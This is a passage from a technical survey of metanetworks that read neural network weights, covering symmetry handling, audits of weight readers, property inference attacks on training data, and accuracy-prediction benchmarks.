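they become (1, 3) and (−1, 4), and the score is −1 + 12 = 11 again.

Reordering the query and key entries together is the special case in which $A$ is a permutation matrix. A general $A$ mixes the entries, so it does not correspond to any renaming of nodes. $A$ can be any invertible matrix as long as the model does nothing else to the queries and keys before comparing them. The value matrix and the matrix that combines the heads' outputs allow the same kind of change, with a separate invertible matrix for each head. With 64 entries per head, each of these invertible matrices has 64 × 64 = 4,096 free numbers.

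Low-rank adapters (LoRA) have this symmetry too. They reduce the number of parameters trained during fine-tuning by keeping a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adding a product $BC$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $C$ is short and wide. Replacing $B$ with $BM$ and $C$ with $M^{-1}C$ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible $M$. A metanetwork could avoid the ambiguity by taking the product as input instead of the factors, but the product is much larger. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, the factors have 65,536 numbers and the product almost 17 million. Putterman and colleagues, whose work Dayan and colleagues cite, designed metanetworks for adapters that are equivariant to these transformations.

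### Building rescaling into a graph metanetwork

In the scale-equivariant graph metanetwork (ScaleGMN) of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, internal vectors scale with the neurons and weights they describe. If each neuron $i$ has its incoming weights multiplied by $q_i$ and its outgoing weights divided by $q_i$, its node vector must also be multiplied by $q_i$. The vector of the edge from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ must be multiplied by $q_i/q_j$, as the weight itself is.

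The message along that edge multiplies the edge's vector by the sender's vector, after a linear map of each. The factors combine to

$$\frac{q_i}{q_j} \times q_j = q_i,$$

so the sender's factor disappears and the message has the factor of the neuron that receives it. In the small network, the first hidden neuron has the value 1 in the original and 2 in the rescaled copy. Multiplied by the outgoing weights 3 and 1.5, both give 3.

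The update is harder because an ordinary neural network does not keep factors intact. Even the simple function $x + 1$ fails, since doubling the input 3 gives 7 and not twice 4. ScaleGMN instead uses functions of the form

$$f(x) = \Gamma x \odot \rho\!\left(\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}\right),$$

where $\Gamma$ is a learned matrix and $\rho$ is an ordinary neural network. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8) when divided by their length, so $\rho$ gives the same result for both, while $\Gamma x$ doubles. As *Symmetry-Aware Fully-Amortized Optimization with Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2025) explains, a function that scales with its input still does so after multiplication by one that ignores scale.

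ScaleGMN handles sign flips with $g(x) + g(-x)$, where $g$ is a small neural network, because this sum is the same for $x$ and $-x$. Dividing by the length would leave the sign in place. To produce one answer for the whole network, ScaleGMN removes the factor from each hidden node's vector in the same way and pools the vectors with Deep Sets.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues prove that, despite these restrictions, a version of ScaleGMN with messages in both directions can simulate the forward pass of an input network with $L$ layers in $L$ rounds. It can also simulate the backward pass, which computes gradients, in $2L$ rounds.

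The gain was large for INRs with sine activations, where the added symmetry is the sign flip. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, accuracy rose to 80.8%, from 68.9% for the best metanetwork with only neuron-order symmetry built in. On MNIST, it rose from 91.4% to 96.6%, slightly below the accuracy of the transformer with probe features by Kofinas and colleagues.

The gain in predicting the accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers was tiny for ReLU networks, where Kendall's tau, a rank correlation between predicted and true accuracies, rose from 0.927 to 0.928. For tanh networks, it rose from 0.934 to about 0.94. A likely reason is that random starting weights are as often positive as negative, so separately trained networks differ in many signs, while networks trained in similar ways rarely differ by large rescalings.

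Training on transformed copies was a poor substitute for building the symmetry into the model. On Fashion-MNIST, adding sign-flipped copies raised the accuracy of Kofinas and colleagues' graph network from 68.0% to 72.0%, still well below ScaleGMN. Adding rescaled copies of ReLU networks made all three metanetworks in that test worse. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues point out that the scaling factors have no upper limit, so it is hard to choose a good range to sample from.

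ScaleGMN handles fully connected and convolutional networks, but not residual connections, normalisation layers or the symmetries of softmax. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* lists two other designs with rescaling symmetry built in, Monomial-NFN and MAGEP-NFN, which extend equivariant linear layers instead of graph networks.

### Rescaling as a defence

Ganju and colleagues proposed rescaling as a defence against their own property inference attack. Before publishing a ReLU network, the owner multiplies each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by a random positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. The network's outputs stay the same, but its parameters no longer look like those of the shadow models the attacker trained on.

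Rescaling a network's neurons can sharply reduce the accuracy of a metanetwork that isn't designed to handle it. In *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a set model to recognise six kinds of shape from the weights of small ReLU networks that stored them. When they reordered the networks' neurons and rescaled them by factors between 1/16 and 16, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 20.0%, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing. The set model ignores neuron order, so the rescaling caused the drop.

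But an attacker can undo the rescaling without knowing the factors. The attacker divides each neuron's incoming weights and bias by their length and multiplies its outgoing weights by the same number, which turns (2, −1, 1.5, 5) back into (1, −1, 3, 5). In a deeper network, the attacker works from the first hidden layer to the last. If the shadow models go through the same steps, the defence has no effect. The set model that Cha and colleagues trained on normalised weights kept 95.0% accuracy after the same changes.

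Rescaling does not protect a network against attacks that send it inputs and analyse the outputs. The original and the rescaled copy both give 6 at $x = 2$, and they agree at every other input too, apart from rounding. Any defence that preserves the function exactly has this limit, because the attacker receives the same outputs.

### Does a stable answer mean the metanetwork has read the function?

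Cha and colleagues call their tests orbit audits. An orbit is the collection of all the parameter settings that one can reach from a network by chosen changes that preserve its function. An audit compares a model's predictions for the original weights with its predictions for other members of the orbit, and records how many change as well as how many are correct. The table shows the results for 120 networks that store shapes and 200 that store MNIST digits, all with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. "After" means after reordering and rescaling, and all figures are percentages:

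| Model | Shapes: before | After | Changed | MNIST: before | After | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set model | 96.7 | 20.0 | 80.8 | 68.5 | 20.0 | 83.5 |
| Set model with augmentation | 100.0 | 95.0 | 5.0 | 66.0 | 55.5 | 38.0 |
| Set model, normalised weights | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 0.0 |
| Linear model, normalised and sorted vector | 71.7 | 71.7 | 0.0 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 0.0 |
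| Linear model, network outputs | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 0.0 |

A model's predictions can change much more than its accuracy does. On MNIST, the set model with augmentation lost 10.5 points of accuracy, but 38% of its predictions changed. Predictions went from right to wrong for 38 of the 200 networks and from wrong to right for 17, so their effects on accuracy partly cancelled out.

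The last three models never change their predictions, yet their accuracy on MNIST ranges from 33.5% to 74.0%. Stability is necessary for identifying the function a network computes, but it is weak evidence that a model has done so, because a model that always gave the same answer would also be perfectly stable.

Graph metanetworks were also vulnerable to symmetries they do not build in. On INRs of CIFAR-10 photographs, Cha and colleagues shifted the hidden biases by whole periods of the sine. The accuracy of MPGMN, a graph metanetwork, fell from 25.2% to 12.9%, where guessing gives 10%. The accuracy of HiddenProbe, which reads the values inside the hidden neurons for a few learned inputs, fell from 30.0% to 21.9%. Wrapping these values back into one period stopped the phase shifts from changing any predictions, but sign flips still changed 19.1% of predictions.

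The size of the effect varied a lot. In a larger test with 10,000 INRs and HiddenProbe's published training settings, the same one-period shift changed 7.3% of predictions and barely affected accuracy.

In another experiment, Cha and colleagues tested whether having the right information is enough for a model to perform well. They put MNIST networks into a standard form and gave a neural network the hidden neurons' outputs, their outgoing weights and the output bias. Multiplying and adding these numbers gives the stored image exactly, but the trained model reached only 38.7% accuracy. When the researchers did this arithmetic first and gave the model the result, accuracy was 81.5%. The two versions had inputs of different sizes, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but it still illustrates the gap between what a model could compute and what it learns in training, which the expressivity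 theorems do not address.

*When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (Kumar and Najan, 2026) raises the further objection that a model might detect a regularity in trained weights that happens to correlate with the right answer. If the regularity survives reordering and rescaling, the model passes every audit without computing anything about the function. The paper proposes the opposite test, which changes the function but keeps each layer's statistics. The test permutes the outgoing weights of the last hidden layer and leaves the incoming weights in place. In the small network, this turns (1, −1, 3, 5) into (1, −1, 5, 3). The model's answer then changes if it follows the computation, but not if it relies on layer statistics.

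The test is informative only if layer statistics can predict the right answer and the effect is specific to the chosen permutation. Kumar and Najan found no existing collection of networks that met both conditions. In a set of 60 CIFAR-10 classifiers, layer statistics did predict accuracy, but the accuracy after swapping two random columns of the last layer had a correlation of 0.975 with the accuracy after the chosen rewiring. A model could therefore predict the new accuracy without taking the particular rewiring into account.

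Kumar and Najan then built networks with a shortcut. A program that used only the shortcut was right on 94.8% of the original inputs, so accuracy hardly distinguished it from a program that ran the network. After they rewired the networks to compute a new function, the shortcut program matched that function on only 5.7% of the inputs whose answer had changed. In a similar test, the language model Qwen3.8-27B, which read the weights as text and reasoned step by step, matched the new function on 90.6% of such inputs. When it answered without reasoning steps, it showed no sign of using the weights. Kumar and Najan recommend the same test for metanetworks that ignore neuron order by design, since these should still respond to rewiring.

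## Comparisons on inferring properties of the training data

The set encoding was designed for property inference, which can reveal facts about the training data that a network's owner never meant to share. Ganju and colleagues used the parameters of a classifier that recognises smiling faces to infer the relative attractiveness of the people in its training photographs. They also used the parameters of a classifier that detects Bitcoin mining through a computer's performance counters to infer whether its training logs came from machines patched against Meltdown and Spectre, two processor security flaws. An attacker could use the second result to learn whether the owner's machines are still vulnerable.

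### Shadow models and a guessing game

Suri and Evans define the task as a game between a trainer and an analyst. Both know two possible distributions of training data, for example one with 38% women and one with 65%. The trainer picks one at random, draws a dataset from it, trains a network on that dataset and gives it to the analyst. The analyst has to say which distribution the trainer picked, and random guessing is right half the time.

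The analyst trains shadow models on data from both distributions, then trains a metanetwork on the shadow models' parameters. In a careful experiment, the researchers first divide their records into two separate pools, one for the analyst and one for the trainer. They train the shadow models on data from the analyst's pool and the target networks on data from the trainer's pool, then measure the metanetwork's accuracy on the target networks.

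Suri and Evans trained 800 shadow models and 1,000 target models for each distribution, so comparing two distributions required 3,600 networks. The networks must also perform their own task reasonably well. Berthold keeps only those with more than 90% accuracy, because training may otherwise have changed the parameters too little to leave a recognisable pattern.

The metanetwork can use any difference between the two groups of shadow models. If the training sets with 65% women also happen to be smaller, it can learn to recognise networks trained on less data. Its accuracy will look just as good, even though it has not learned to infer the proportion of women.

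### Ganju's three encodings

Ganju's 2018 thesis compared the sorted vector, the graph and the group of sets on a synthetic dataset, US Census data and MNIST. All three encodings made the attack more effective, and the group of sets worked best.

Ganju and colleagues published their paper on the set encoding later that year. EPFL dlab's code implements three attacks from that paper, which read parameters as an unsorted vector, a sorted vector and sets, respectively. None of them uses the graph encoding. Berthold also cites the paper for the finding that sets gave the most successful attack.

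Sets probably beat the sorted vector because they make better use of a limited number of shadow models. For the first hidden layer of Berthold's Census networks, a fully connected metanetwork that takes a flat vector needs separate coefficients for all 16,320 parameters and gets one training example per shadow model. A set metanetwork applies the same φ to all 32 neurons, so 1,600 shadow models provide 51,200 examples for training φ. Near-ties in the sorting key could also have hurt the sorted vector.

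The graph result is harder to apply today because the thesis's graph model is older than the graph metanetworks described earlier, which were designed for reading weights and date from 2023 and later. The thesis compares one early set model with one early graph model, which is weak evidence about the two encodings in general.

EPFL dlab's software would make it easy to repeat the comparison between vectors and sets, because it trains one collection of shadow models and targets and runs all three attacks on it. Its standard small network has 4 inputs, hidden layers of 16 and 4 neurons, and 2 outputs. The hidden neurons can be ordered in 16! × 4!, or about 5 × 10¹⁴, ways, while the largest classification experiment in the configuration files uses 2,048 shadow models.

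The software can also attack logistic regression, which would be a useful control because it has no hidden neurons and therefore no arbitrary neuron order to remove. If set encodings also beat the flat vector there, that advantage must have another cause.

### Flat vectors from convolutional networks

Parisot, Pejó and Spagnuelo (2021), in *Property Inference Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, used flat vectors without sorting. Their input networks classified photographs by whether the person's mouth was open, and the property to infer was whether men made up at least 70% of the training photographs. For each of nine architectures, they trained 1,800 networks and used 1,500 to train the metanetwork and 200 to test it. The metanetwork was a fully connected network with 10 hidden neurons.

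The attack's accuracy ranged from 56% to 80% depending on the architecture, and was below 67% for most architectures. Parisot and colleagues note that Ganju and colleagues reached almost perfect accuracy with encodings that ignore neuron order. Parisot and colleagues expect such encodings to improve the attack.

That may be true, but the two sets of results do not show it, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Parisot and colleagues drew each dataset's share of men at random from the range above or below 70%. A network trained on 69% men and one trained on 71% therefore belong to different classes, and no encoding could reliably separate them. Ganju and colleagues only had to distinguish networks trained on 38% women from networks trained on 65%. Parisot and colleagues also used the same settings for all nine architectures, and expect that tuning the metanetwork for each one would raise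 its accuracy.

For most of the architectures, the weights of the fully connected layers alone were at least as useful as all the weights together. But Suri and Evans, who used sets, found that in networks trained to detect smiles in the same collection of photographs, the convolutional layers were much more informative about the share of women than the fully connected layers. In networks that predicted gender, the fully connected layers were more informative about the share of old people. Which layers are most useful seems to depend on the property and the task, and may also depend on the encoding.

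### The re-test by Suri and Evans

Suri and Evans repeated two of Ganju and colleagues' Census experiments, first in the original design and then in a stricter one. In the original design, the shadow and target models could share training records, and changing the proportion of women or white people could also change the dataset's size or label balance. Suri and Evans closely reproduced the published accuracies with this design. In the stricter design, they trained the shadow and target models on separate pools of records, made all the training sets the same size and kept the label balance constant.

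They also tried two attacks that use only the target's answers and never its parameters:

- The Loss Test measures the target's accuracy on test data from each of the two distributions and picks the distribution with the higher accuracy. It needs no shadow models.
- The Threshold Test trains 50 networks per distribution and finds the test data on which the accuracies of the two groups differ most. It then chooses a cut-off between the groups and checks on which side of it the target falls.

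The results, in percent correct, were:

| Distributions | Sets, original design | Sets, controlled | Threshold Test, controlled | Loss Test, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% or 65% women | 97 | 62.1 | 62.7 | 50 |
| 0% or 87% white | 100 | 99.9 | 92.4 | 50.1 |

When inferring the share of women, the metanetwork lost most of its advantage over guessing. The Threshold Test did equally well with one-sixteenth as many shadow models; the 0.6-point difference is well within the variation between runs. For the share of white people, the metanetwork kept its near-perfect score and was clearly better than the Threshold Test.

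In the controlled test, reading all the network's parameters gave an accuracy of 62.1%, slightly lower than an analyst could get from one training record. An analyst with no access to the network could learn the sex of one randomly chosen person in the training data, then answer "65% women" if that person is a woman and "38% women" otherwise. This is right in 65% of cases when the true share is 65% and in 62% of cases when it is 38%, an average of 63.5%. An accuracy of 97% would take roughly 45 records.

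The race experiment is far easier. If the analyst sees three records and answers "87% white" whenever at least one person is white, the answer is wrong only when the share is 87% and all three are non-white. This happens in ½ × 0.13³, or about 0.1%, of games. So three records would match the metanetwork's 99.9% accuracy, and one record would give 93.5%, slightly above the Threshold Test's accuracy.

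Suri and Evans use a similar scale to compare attacks on different pairs of distributions. For shares $\alpha_0 < \alpha_1$ and an attack with accuracy $\omega$, the number of leaked records is

$$n_{\text{leaked}} = \frac{\log\big(4\omega(1-\omega)\big)}{\log r}, \qquad r = \max\left(\frac{\alpha_0}{\alpha_1},\; \frac{1-\alpha_1}{1-\alpha_0}\right).$$

For 38% and 65% women, $r$ is 0.585. The formula gives 4.0 records for an accuracy of 97% and 0.11 for 62.1%. These numbers are lower than in the direct calculation because the formula relies on an upper bound for what $n$ records can reveal, and the real test does worse than the bound. They are useful for ranking attacks but shouldn't be taken as literal counts. (Suri and Evans print 0.03 for the Threshold Test on this pair, where their formula gives 0.12.)

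### What the metanetwork had learned

Suri and Evans conclude that the original attack was detecting differences between the datasets other than the share of women. Label balance could be one of them. For example, if 10% of the men and 4% of the women in the data earn more than $50,000, a dataset with 38% women has 7.7% high earners, and one with 65% women has 6.1%. A network trained on fewer high earners will tend to predict high incomes less often. Training can achieve this by lowering a single output bias, which the metanetwork could then use as a sign of more women.

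This clue might sometimes work in practice, because a real dataset with more women may well have fewer high earners. But it would mislead the analyst if the owner had balanced the labels before training, or if the share of high earners differed for another reason.

Overlapping records can have an even larger effect. In another experiment, the input networks detected bots in graphs of network traffic, and the property to infer was the average clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of a node are also connected. When the analyst and the trainer drew on the same data, the metanetwork was almost always right, even when trained on only ten models. With separate data, its accuracy fell to about 51%.

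These results concern the property and the design of the experiment. Every metanetwork in the re-test used the set encoding, so the fall from 97% to 62.1% is not evidence in favor of flat vectors or graphs, which might have shown just as large a fall.

The re-test makes Ganju's ranking harder to interpret. If the thesis built its Census datasets in the same way as the paper, the ranking shows which encoding best revealed any difference between the two groups of networks, including differences in dataset size and label balance, but not that sets are best at revealing the property itself. The ranking is still some evidence about the encodings, since a metanetwork has to extract information from weights well to exploit a subtle shortcut.

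Neither Census pair would be a good test of whether another encoding outperforms the set metanetwork. When the training data are either 0% or 87% white, the set metanetwork is so accurate that another encoding could gain only a tenth of a percentage point. When they are either 38% or 65% women, its accuracy is only 12 points above guessing and varies by about 2 points between runs, so small differences between encodings would be hard to detect.

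A better candidate is RSNA Bone Age, a collection of hand X-rays. Here the input networks predict whether a patient is older than a certain age, and the property is the share of female patients. The metanetwork's median leakage was about 6 records by Suri and Evans's formula, compared with 0.2 or less for the two tests that use only the networks' answers. A 20-point difference in the share of female patients was enough for 75% accuracy, while the Census data required a 50-point difference.

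The Bone Age networks may also suit the set encoding particularly well. Each has two layers that take features from a pretrained image model as input. If those features have the same order in every network, as the inputs do in the Census networks, only the order of the neurons in the single hidden layer is arbitrary. The set metanetwork's sum removes that order for the first layer of weights, which probably holds most of the parameters.

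Later work has mostly adopted sets without testing the alternatives again. *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference* (Tian, 2023) reviews several earlier attacks and notes that all those with access to parameters use the encoding by Ganju and colleagues. The comparison with layer statistics by Shin and colleagues does not provide the missing test, because their fine-tuned networks had no arbitrary neuron order to remove.

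### Estimating a share

Choosing between two known distributions is an artificial task, since a real analyst would rarely know that the share of women is either 38% or 65%. Suri and Evans therefore also trained set metanetworks to estimate the share directly, using shadow models whose training data had shares from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, or from 20% to 80% for the X-rays. Always answering 50% would give a mean squared error of 0.1 over the full range. On the Census data, the metanetworks did barely better than that for the share of white people, with an error of 0.091, while their error for the share of women was 0.053. On the X-rays, the error was 0.001, so a typical estimate was off by about 3 percentage points.

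These metanetworks were also better at the original two-way choice, which Suri and Evans made by picking the share nearer to each estimate. Accuracy rose by about 15 points on the X-rays and by about 4 for the share of women in the smile-detection photographs. They attribute the gain to the wider range of shadow models. A fair comparison of encodings would therefore have to use the same shadow models for each.

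Ramakrishna and Dán (2022), in *Inferring Class Label Distribution of Training Data from Classifiers*, estimated the share of each label in the training data, which for the Census networks means the proportion of high earners. They gave Ganju and colleagues' metanetwork the target's accuracy for each label on separate test data, because a network is usually more accurate on labels that were common in training. They also reduced the number of parameters in φ by adding each sending neuron's value to its weight instead of listing the values separately.

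The second change has a cost. Suppose the two hidden neurons of the small network from the first section have the values $A$ and $B$, and the output neuron weights them by 3 and 5. With $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ for the metanetwork's coefficients, the output neuron's value is

$$\phi\big(\omega_1(3 + A) + \omega_2(5 + B)\big).$$

Swapping the hidden neurons gives $\phi(\omega_1(5 + B) + \omega_2(3 + A))$. This expression equals the original for every network of this shape only if $\omega_1 = \omega_2$. In that case, the sum depends only on $3 + 5 + A + B$, and the network (1, −1, 5, 3) has the same total even though it computes a different function. So the metanetwork must either depend on neuron order or ignore which weights belong together, just like a linear model on a flat vector.

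It nevertheless did better than a metanetwork modelled on Ganju and colleagues' design in nearly all the tests. Ramakrishna and Dán measured the squared error over both labels together, for which always answering 50% would give about 0.17. The results for two of their tasks were:

| Step between the shares in training | Census: Ganju-style sets | Census: modified sets | MNIST 0s and 1s: Ganju-style sets | MNIST 0s and 1s: modified sets |
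|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.080 | 0.081 |
| 4 points | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.123 | 0.058 |
| 10 points | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.172 | 0.147 |

Larger steps mean fewer shadow models, and on the Census data the number fell from 800 with steps of 1 point to 88 with steps of 10. The modified metanetwork's advantage was usually larger when shadow models were scarce, as one would expect from a design with fewer parameters. But the added accuracy figures could have the same effect, and the experiment does not separate the two changes. It also does not include a flat vector or graph for comparison. Still, the results suggest that an analyst can estimate label balance fairly well without knowing exactly how the neurons are connected.

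These results also support the explanation that label balance gave the original Census attack a shortcut. An error of 0.016 over two labels means that a typical estimate of the share of high earners was off by about 9 points. The metanetworks of Suri and Evans were typically off by about 23 points when estimating the share of women. Label balance therefore seems easier to infer from these networks than the share of women, although the experiments differ in their details and the differences in label balance in the original attack may have been much smaller than 9 points.

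### Berthold's finer classes

Berthold divided the possible shares of women in the Census data into 2, 4, 5, 10 or 20 equal ranges and trained set metanetworks to choose the right one, a task between a two-way choice and a direct estimate. Each range had 2,304 networks, 2,048 for training and 256 for testing, so using 20 ranges required 46,080 trained networks.

Berthold reports a trade-off between the number of ranges and the accuracy of the attack. Blind guessing is right half the time with two ranges but only 5% of the time with 20, so accuracy alone does not measure how much the analyst learns. A wrong answer can also be close to the truth. If the true share is 51% and the metanetwork chooses the range from 46% to 50%, the analyst still has a good estimate. Berthold therefore measures both accuracy and the squared distance between the predicted and true ranges.

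Because of the same concern, she tested five ways of training the metanetwork. One treats the ranges as unrelated categories, so mistaking the first range for the second is penalized as much as mistaking it for the last. Another trains the metanetwork to predict the midpoint of each range, such as 0.125 for 0% to 25%. The other three train it to answer yes-or-no questions about whether the share exceeds each boundary, and two of these are designed to rule out contradictory answers, such as a share above 50% but not above 25%.

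For 20 ranges, Berthold also tried a hierarchy. One metanetwork first chooses a quarter of the scale, and a second, trained only on that quarter, chooses among its five ranges. Each metanetwork has an easier task, but the second cannot correct a mistake by the first. If the first were right 80% of the time, and the second 60% of the time after a correct first choice, the pair would be right 48% of the time.

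Her experiments address part of Suri and Evans's criticism. Every training set has 11,971 records, so an attacker can't infer anything from dataset size. In her first design, which follows Ganju and colleagues, shadow models and targets train on samples from the same 199,523 records. On average, a record used to train a target is also in the training data of about 6% of the shadow models. Her second design gives 30% of the records to the shadow models and 50% to the targets, with no overlap. It imitates federated learning, in which several participants train one network without sharing their data and one of them might attack the others. In one version, the attacker's pool is 70% women and the targets' pool is 41% women.

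Her sampling controls the share of women in each training set but not the share of high earners, so label balance could still be a clue in both designs. All her metanetworks use set encodings, and she compares different numbers of ranges, training methods and ways of splitting the data.

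## Comparisons on predicting accuracy and classifying networks

Studies of accuracy prediction and of implicit neural representations (INRs) have compared set, graph and flat-vector encodings on the same collections of networks, a comparison that studies of property inference have rarely made since 2018. Most of these comparisons date from 2023 and 2024, and newer metanetworks have since outperformed some of the models tested. Papers from 2026 extend the comparisons to larger and more varied networks.

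### The frequency of a sine wave

Andreis and colleagues compared eight metanetworks on INRs that each reproduce a sine wave. The task is again to predict the wave's frequency. Always guessing the middle of the frequency range gives a mean squared error of about 7.5. The last column of the table shows the square root of the mean squared error, which is roughly the size of a typical error.

| Metanetwork | Its parameters | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
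|---|---|---|---|
| One unordered set of all weights | 99,000 | 2.674 | 1.64 |
| Flat vector | 14,000 | 1.917 | 1.38 |
| NFN, keeps input and output order | 2.8 million | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| StatNN (layer statistics) | 44,000 | 0.937 | 0.97 |
| NFN, ignores input and output order | 2.0 million | 0.911 | 0.95 |
| NFT | 6 million | 0.401 | 0.63 |
| DWSNet | 1.5 million | 0.209 | 0.46 |
| SNE (chunked sets) | 358,000 | 0.098 | 0.31 |

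The unordered set is invariant to neuron order, but it did worse than the flat vector because it doesn't record each weight's position in the network. For example, 3 sin(2x) and 2 sin(3x) are both networks with a single sine neuron. The first has incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3, and the second has the reverse. Their flat vectors are (2, 3) and (3, 2), but their unordered sets are both {2, 3}, so a set model must predict the same frequency for both.

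A parameter's position in a flat vector depends on its layer, which matters, and on the order of neurons within that layer, which is arbitrary. Each INR in the test has 1,153 parameters, and its 32 first-layer weights probably affect the frequency most directly, because they multiply $x$ before the first sine. These weights always fill the same 32 places in the flat vector, even if their order within those places varies, whereas nothing distinguishes them from the other 1,121 parameters in the unordered set.

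StatNN keeps the layers separate but discards all other order, and its error was half that of the flat vector. SNE's error also rose steeply when Andreis and colleagues removed its layer labels. The encoding by Ganju and colleagues, which the test did not include, has one set per layer, so it keeps the layers separate too. The poor result for a single set is therefore no evidence against it.

The gap between the unordered set and the flat vector is uncertain, since their errors varied by 0.74 and 0.24 between runs and the two ranges overlap. SNE also has about 26 times as many parameters as the flat-vector model. Andreis and colleagues report that larger versions of the flat-vector, set and StatNN models overfitted and did poorly. Size cannot explain SNE's lead over DWSNet and NFT, which are both larger than SNE.

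Lim and colleagues used a similar task to compare equivariant metanetworks with repaired flat vectors. Their INRs reproduce waves of the form $a\sin(bx)$. Each metanetwork first learned, without labels, to turn an INR into a vector, and a linear model then had to predict $a$ and $b$ from that vector. Lim and colleagues ran only their own graph metanetwork and took the other results from the paper by Navon and colleagues:

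| Metanetwork | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Flat vector | 7.39 |
| Flat vector, trained on reordered copies | 5.65 |
| Flat vector, networks aligned first | 4.47 |
| DWSNet | 1.39 |
| Graph metanetwork | 1.13 |

Training on reordered copies reduced the flat vector's error by 24%, and alignment reduced it by 40%. DWSNet's error was 81% lower than the plain flat vector's, and the graph metanetwork's was 85% lower. The small networks in this test should be easy to align, so this was a fair test of the two repairs.

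### Accuracy within one architecture

Most papers on accuracy prediction use the zoo that Unterthiner and colleagues trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, in which all networks have the same architecture. The usual score is Kendall's tau. If no two networks tie, the share of pairs that a metanetwork puts in the right order is

$$\frac{1+\tau}{2}.$$

In *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* (2024), the graph transformer scored 0.935 and StatNN, which uses layer statistics, scored 0.915. The transformer therefore put 96.8% of pairs in the right order and StatNN 95.8%, a difference of one pair in a hundred. NFN, whose linear layers have tied coefficients, scored 0.934, and the paper's graph network scored 0.931. The best score in *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) is 0.936. The results on this zoo show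 that layer statistics carry most of the information about accuracy, but they hardly separate the better metanetworks from one another.

The zoo trained on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, leaves more room for improvement. In the 2026 paper, NFT scored 0.858, the static graph network 0.863, the dynamic graph 0.867 and the graph transformer 0.872. The version of NFN that keeps input and output order scored much higher, at 0.931, but Andreis and colleagues measured only 0.862 for it on the SVHN zoo. For the version that ignores input and output order, the two papers report almost the same score, 0.856 and 0.855. The 0.931 figure may come from a different setup or be a mistake. Tied linear layers beat graphs on this zoo if that figure is used, but lose to most of them if 0.862 is used.

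### Networks trained on other images

A predictor trained on one zoo might learn patterns specific to that zoo instead of general signs of accuracy. Andreis and colleagues therefore trained metanetworks on a zoo for one image dataset and tested them on zoos for four, with the architecture unchanged. When they trained on MNIST networks, the average tau over the four test zoos was 0.618 for the flat vector, 0.788 for StatNN and 0.807 for SNE.

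These averages combine an easy test with three harder ones. On new MNIST networks, the flat vector scored 0.878, StatNN 0.926 and SNE 0.941. On networks trained on the other three datasets, they averaged 0.53, 0.74 and 0.76. The same split over all four training zoos gives:

| Metanetwork | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Flat vector | 0.860 | 0.535 |
| StatNN | 0.899 | 0.679 |
| NFN, keeps input and output order | 0.918 | 0.634 |
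| NFN, ignores input and output order | 0.910 | 0.692 |
| SNE | 0.914 | 0.710 |

The flat vector's disadvantage is much larger on other datasets. A predictor that uses it can fit its training zoo fairly well, but much of what it learns does not apply elsewhere.

The version of NFN that keeps the order of outputs scored highest on all four zoos when the dataset stayed the same, but did worse than the other version on new datasets. This makes sense because an output's meaning depends on the dataset. The same output stands for the digit 3 in MNIST and for a dress in Fashion-MNIST, so a rule about its weights may not hold for both. Keeping the output order is right in principle, since the outputs are not interchangeable, but it can let a metanetwork learn rules that are too specific to one dataset.

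SNE's lead over StatNN on other datasets is 0.03, or about one and a half pairs in a hundred. The lead is also less consistent than Andreis and colleagues claim. They write that SNE always comes first or second, but in their results it came third, with 0.648, when trained on CIFAR-10 networks and tested on MNIST networks. One version of NFN scored 0.674 and StatNN scored 0.656.

### Collections with mixed architectures

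Kofinas and colleagues built CNN Wild Park, a collection of 117,241 saved states of 2,800 varied convolutional networks. On this collection, StatNN scored 0.719, the graph network 0.804 and the graph transformer 0.817. These scores mean that the transformer ordered 90.9% of pairs correctly and StatNN 86.0%. This gap is much larger than the one for networks with identical architectures.

Part of that gap comes from information about the architecture rather than better use of the weights. The graphs record each network's activation functions, while StatNN receives only statistics of the weights and biases. When Kofinas and colleagues removed the activation functions from the graphs, the transformer fell to 0.728, almost level with StatNN, but the graph network fell only to 0.778 and kept most of its lead. Adding a short description of the architecture to StatNN's 2024 inputs would have made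 it a stronger baseline.

The dynamic graph in *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* raised the score on this zoo to 0.874 in 2026, which means it ranked 93.7% of pairs correctly. The model had about as many parameters as the static graph models, roughly 0.4 million, so size does not explain the gain. Its advantage was only 0.001 when the networks had identical architectures, so following the order of a network's computation seems to help most when that order varies between networks.

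Lim and colleagues compared a graph with a flat vector and an unordered set on their mixed collection of ResNets, transformers and other CIFAR-10 classifiers, and on a second collection that contains only convolutional networks (CNNs) of different sizes. Input networks of different sizes have flat vectors of different lengths, so Lim and colleagues read the vectors with a design by Eilertsen and colleagues, which slides small filters along the list. They trained on 15,000 networks, then on a tenth as many, and finally only on narrow networks while testing on wider ones. The table shows Kendall's tau:

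| Collection and training set | Unordered set | Flat vector | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNs, 15,000 networks | 0.697 | 0.876 | 0.915 |
| CNNs, 1,500 networks | 0.648 | 0.762 | 0.797 |
| CNNs, narrow networks only | 0.683 | 0.760 | 0.870 |
| Mixed, 15,000 networks | 0.559 | 0.883 | 0.908 |
| Mixed, 1,500 networks | 0.290 | 0.758 | 0.828 |
| Mixed, narrow networks only | 0.380 | 0.566 | 0.780 |

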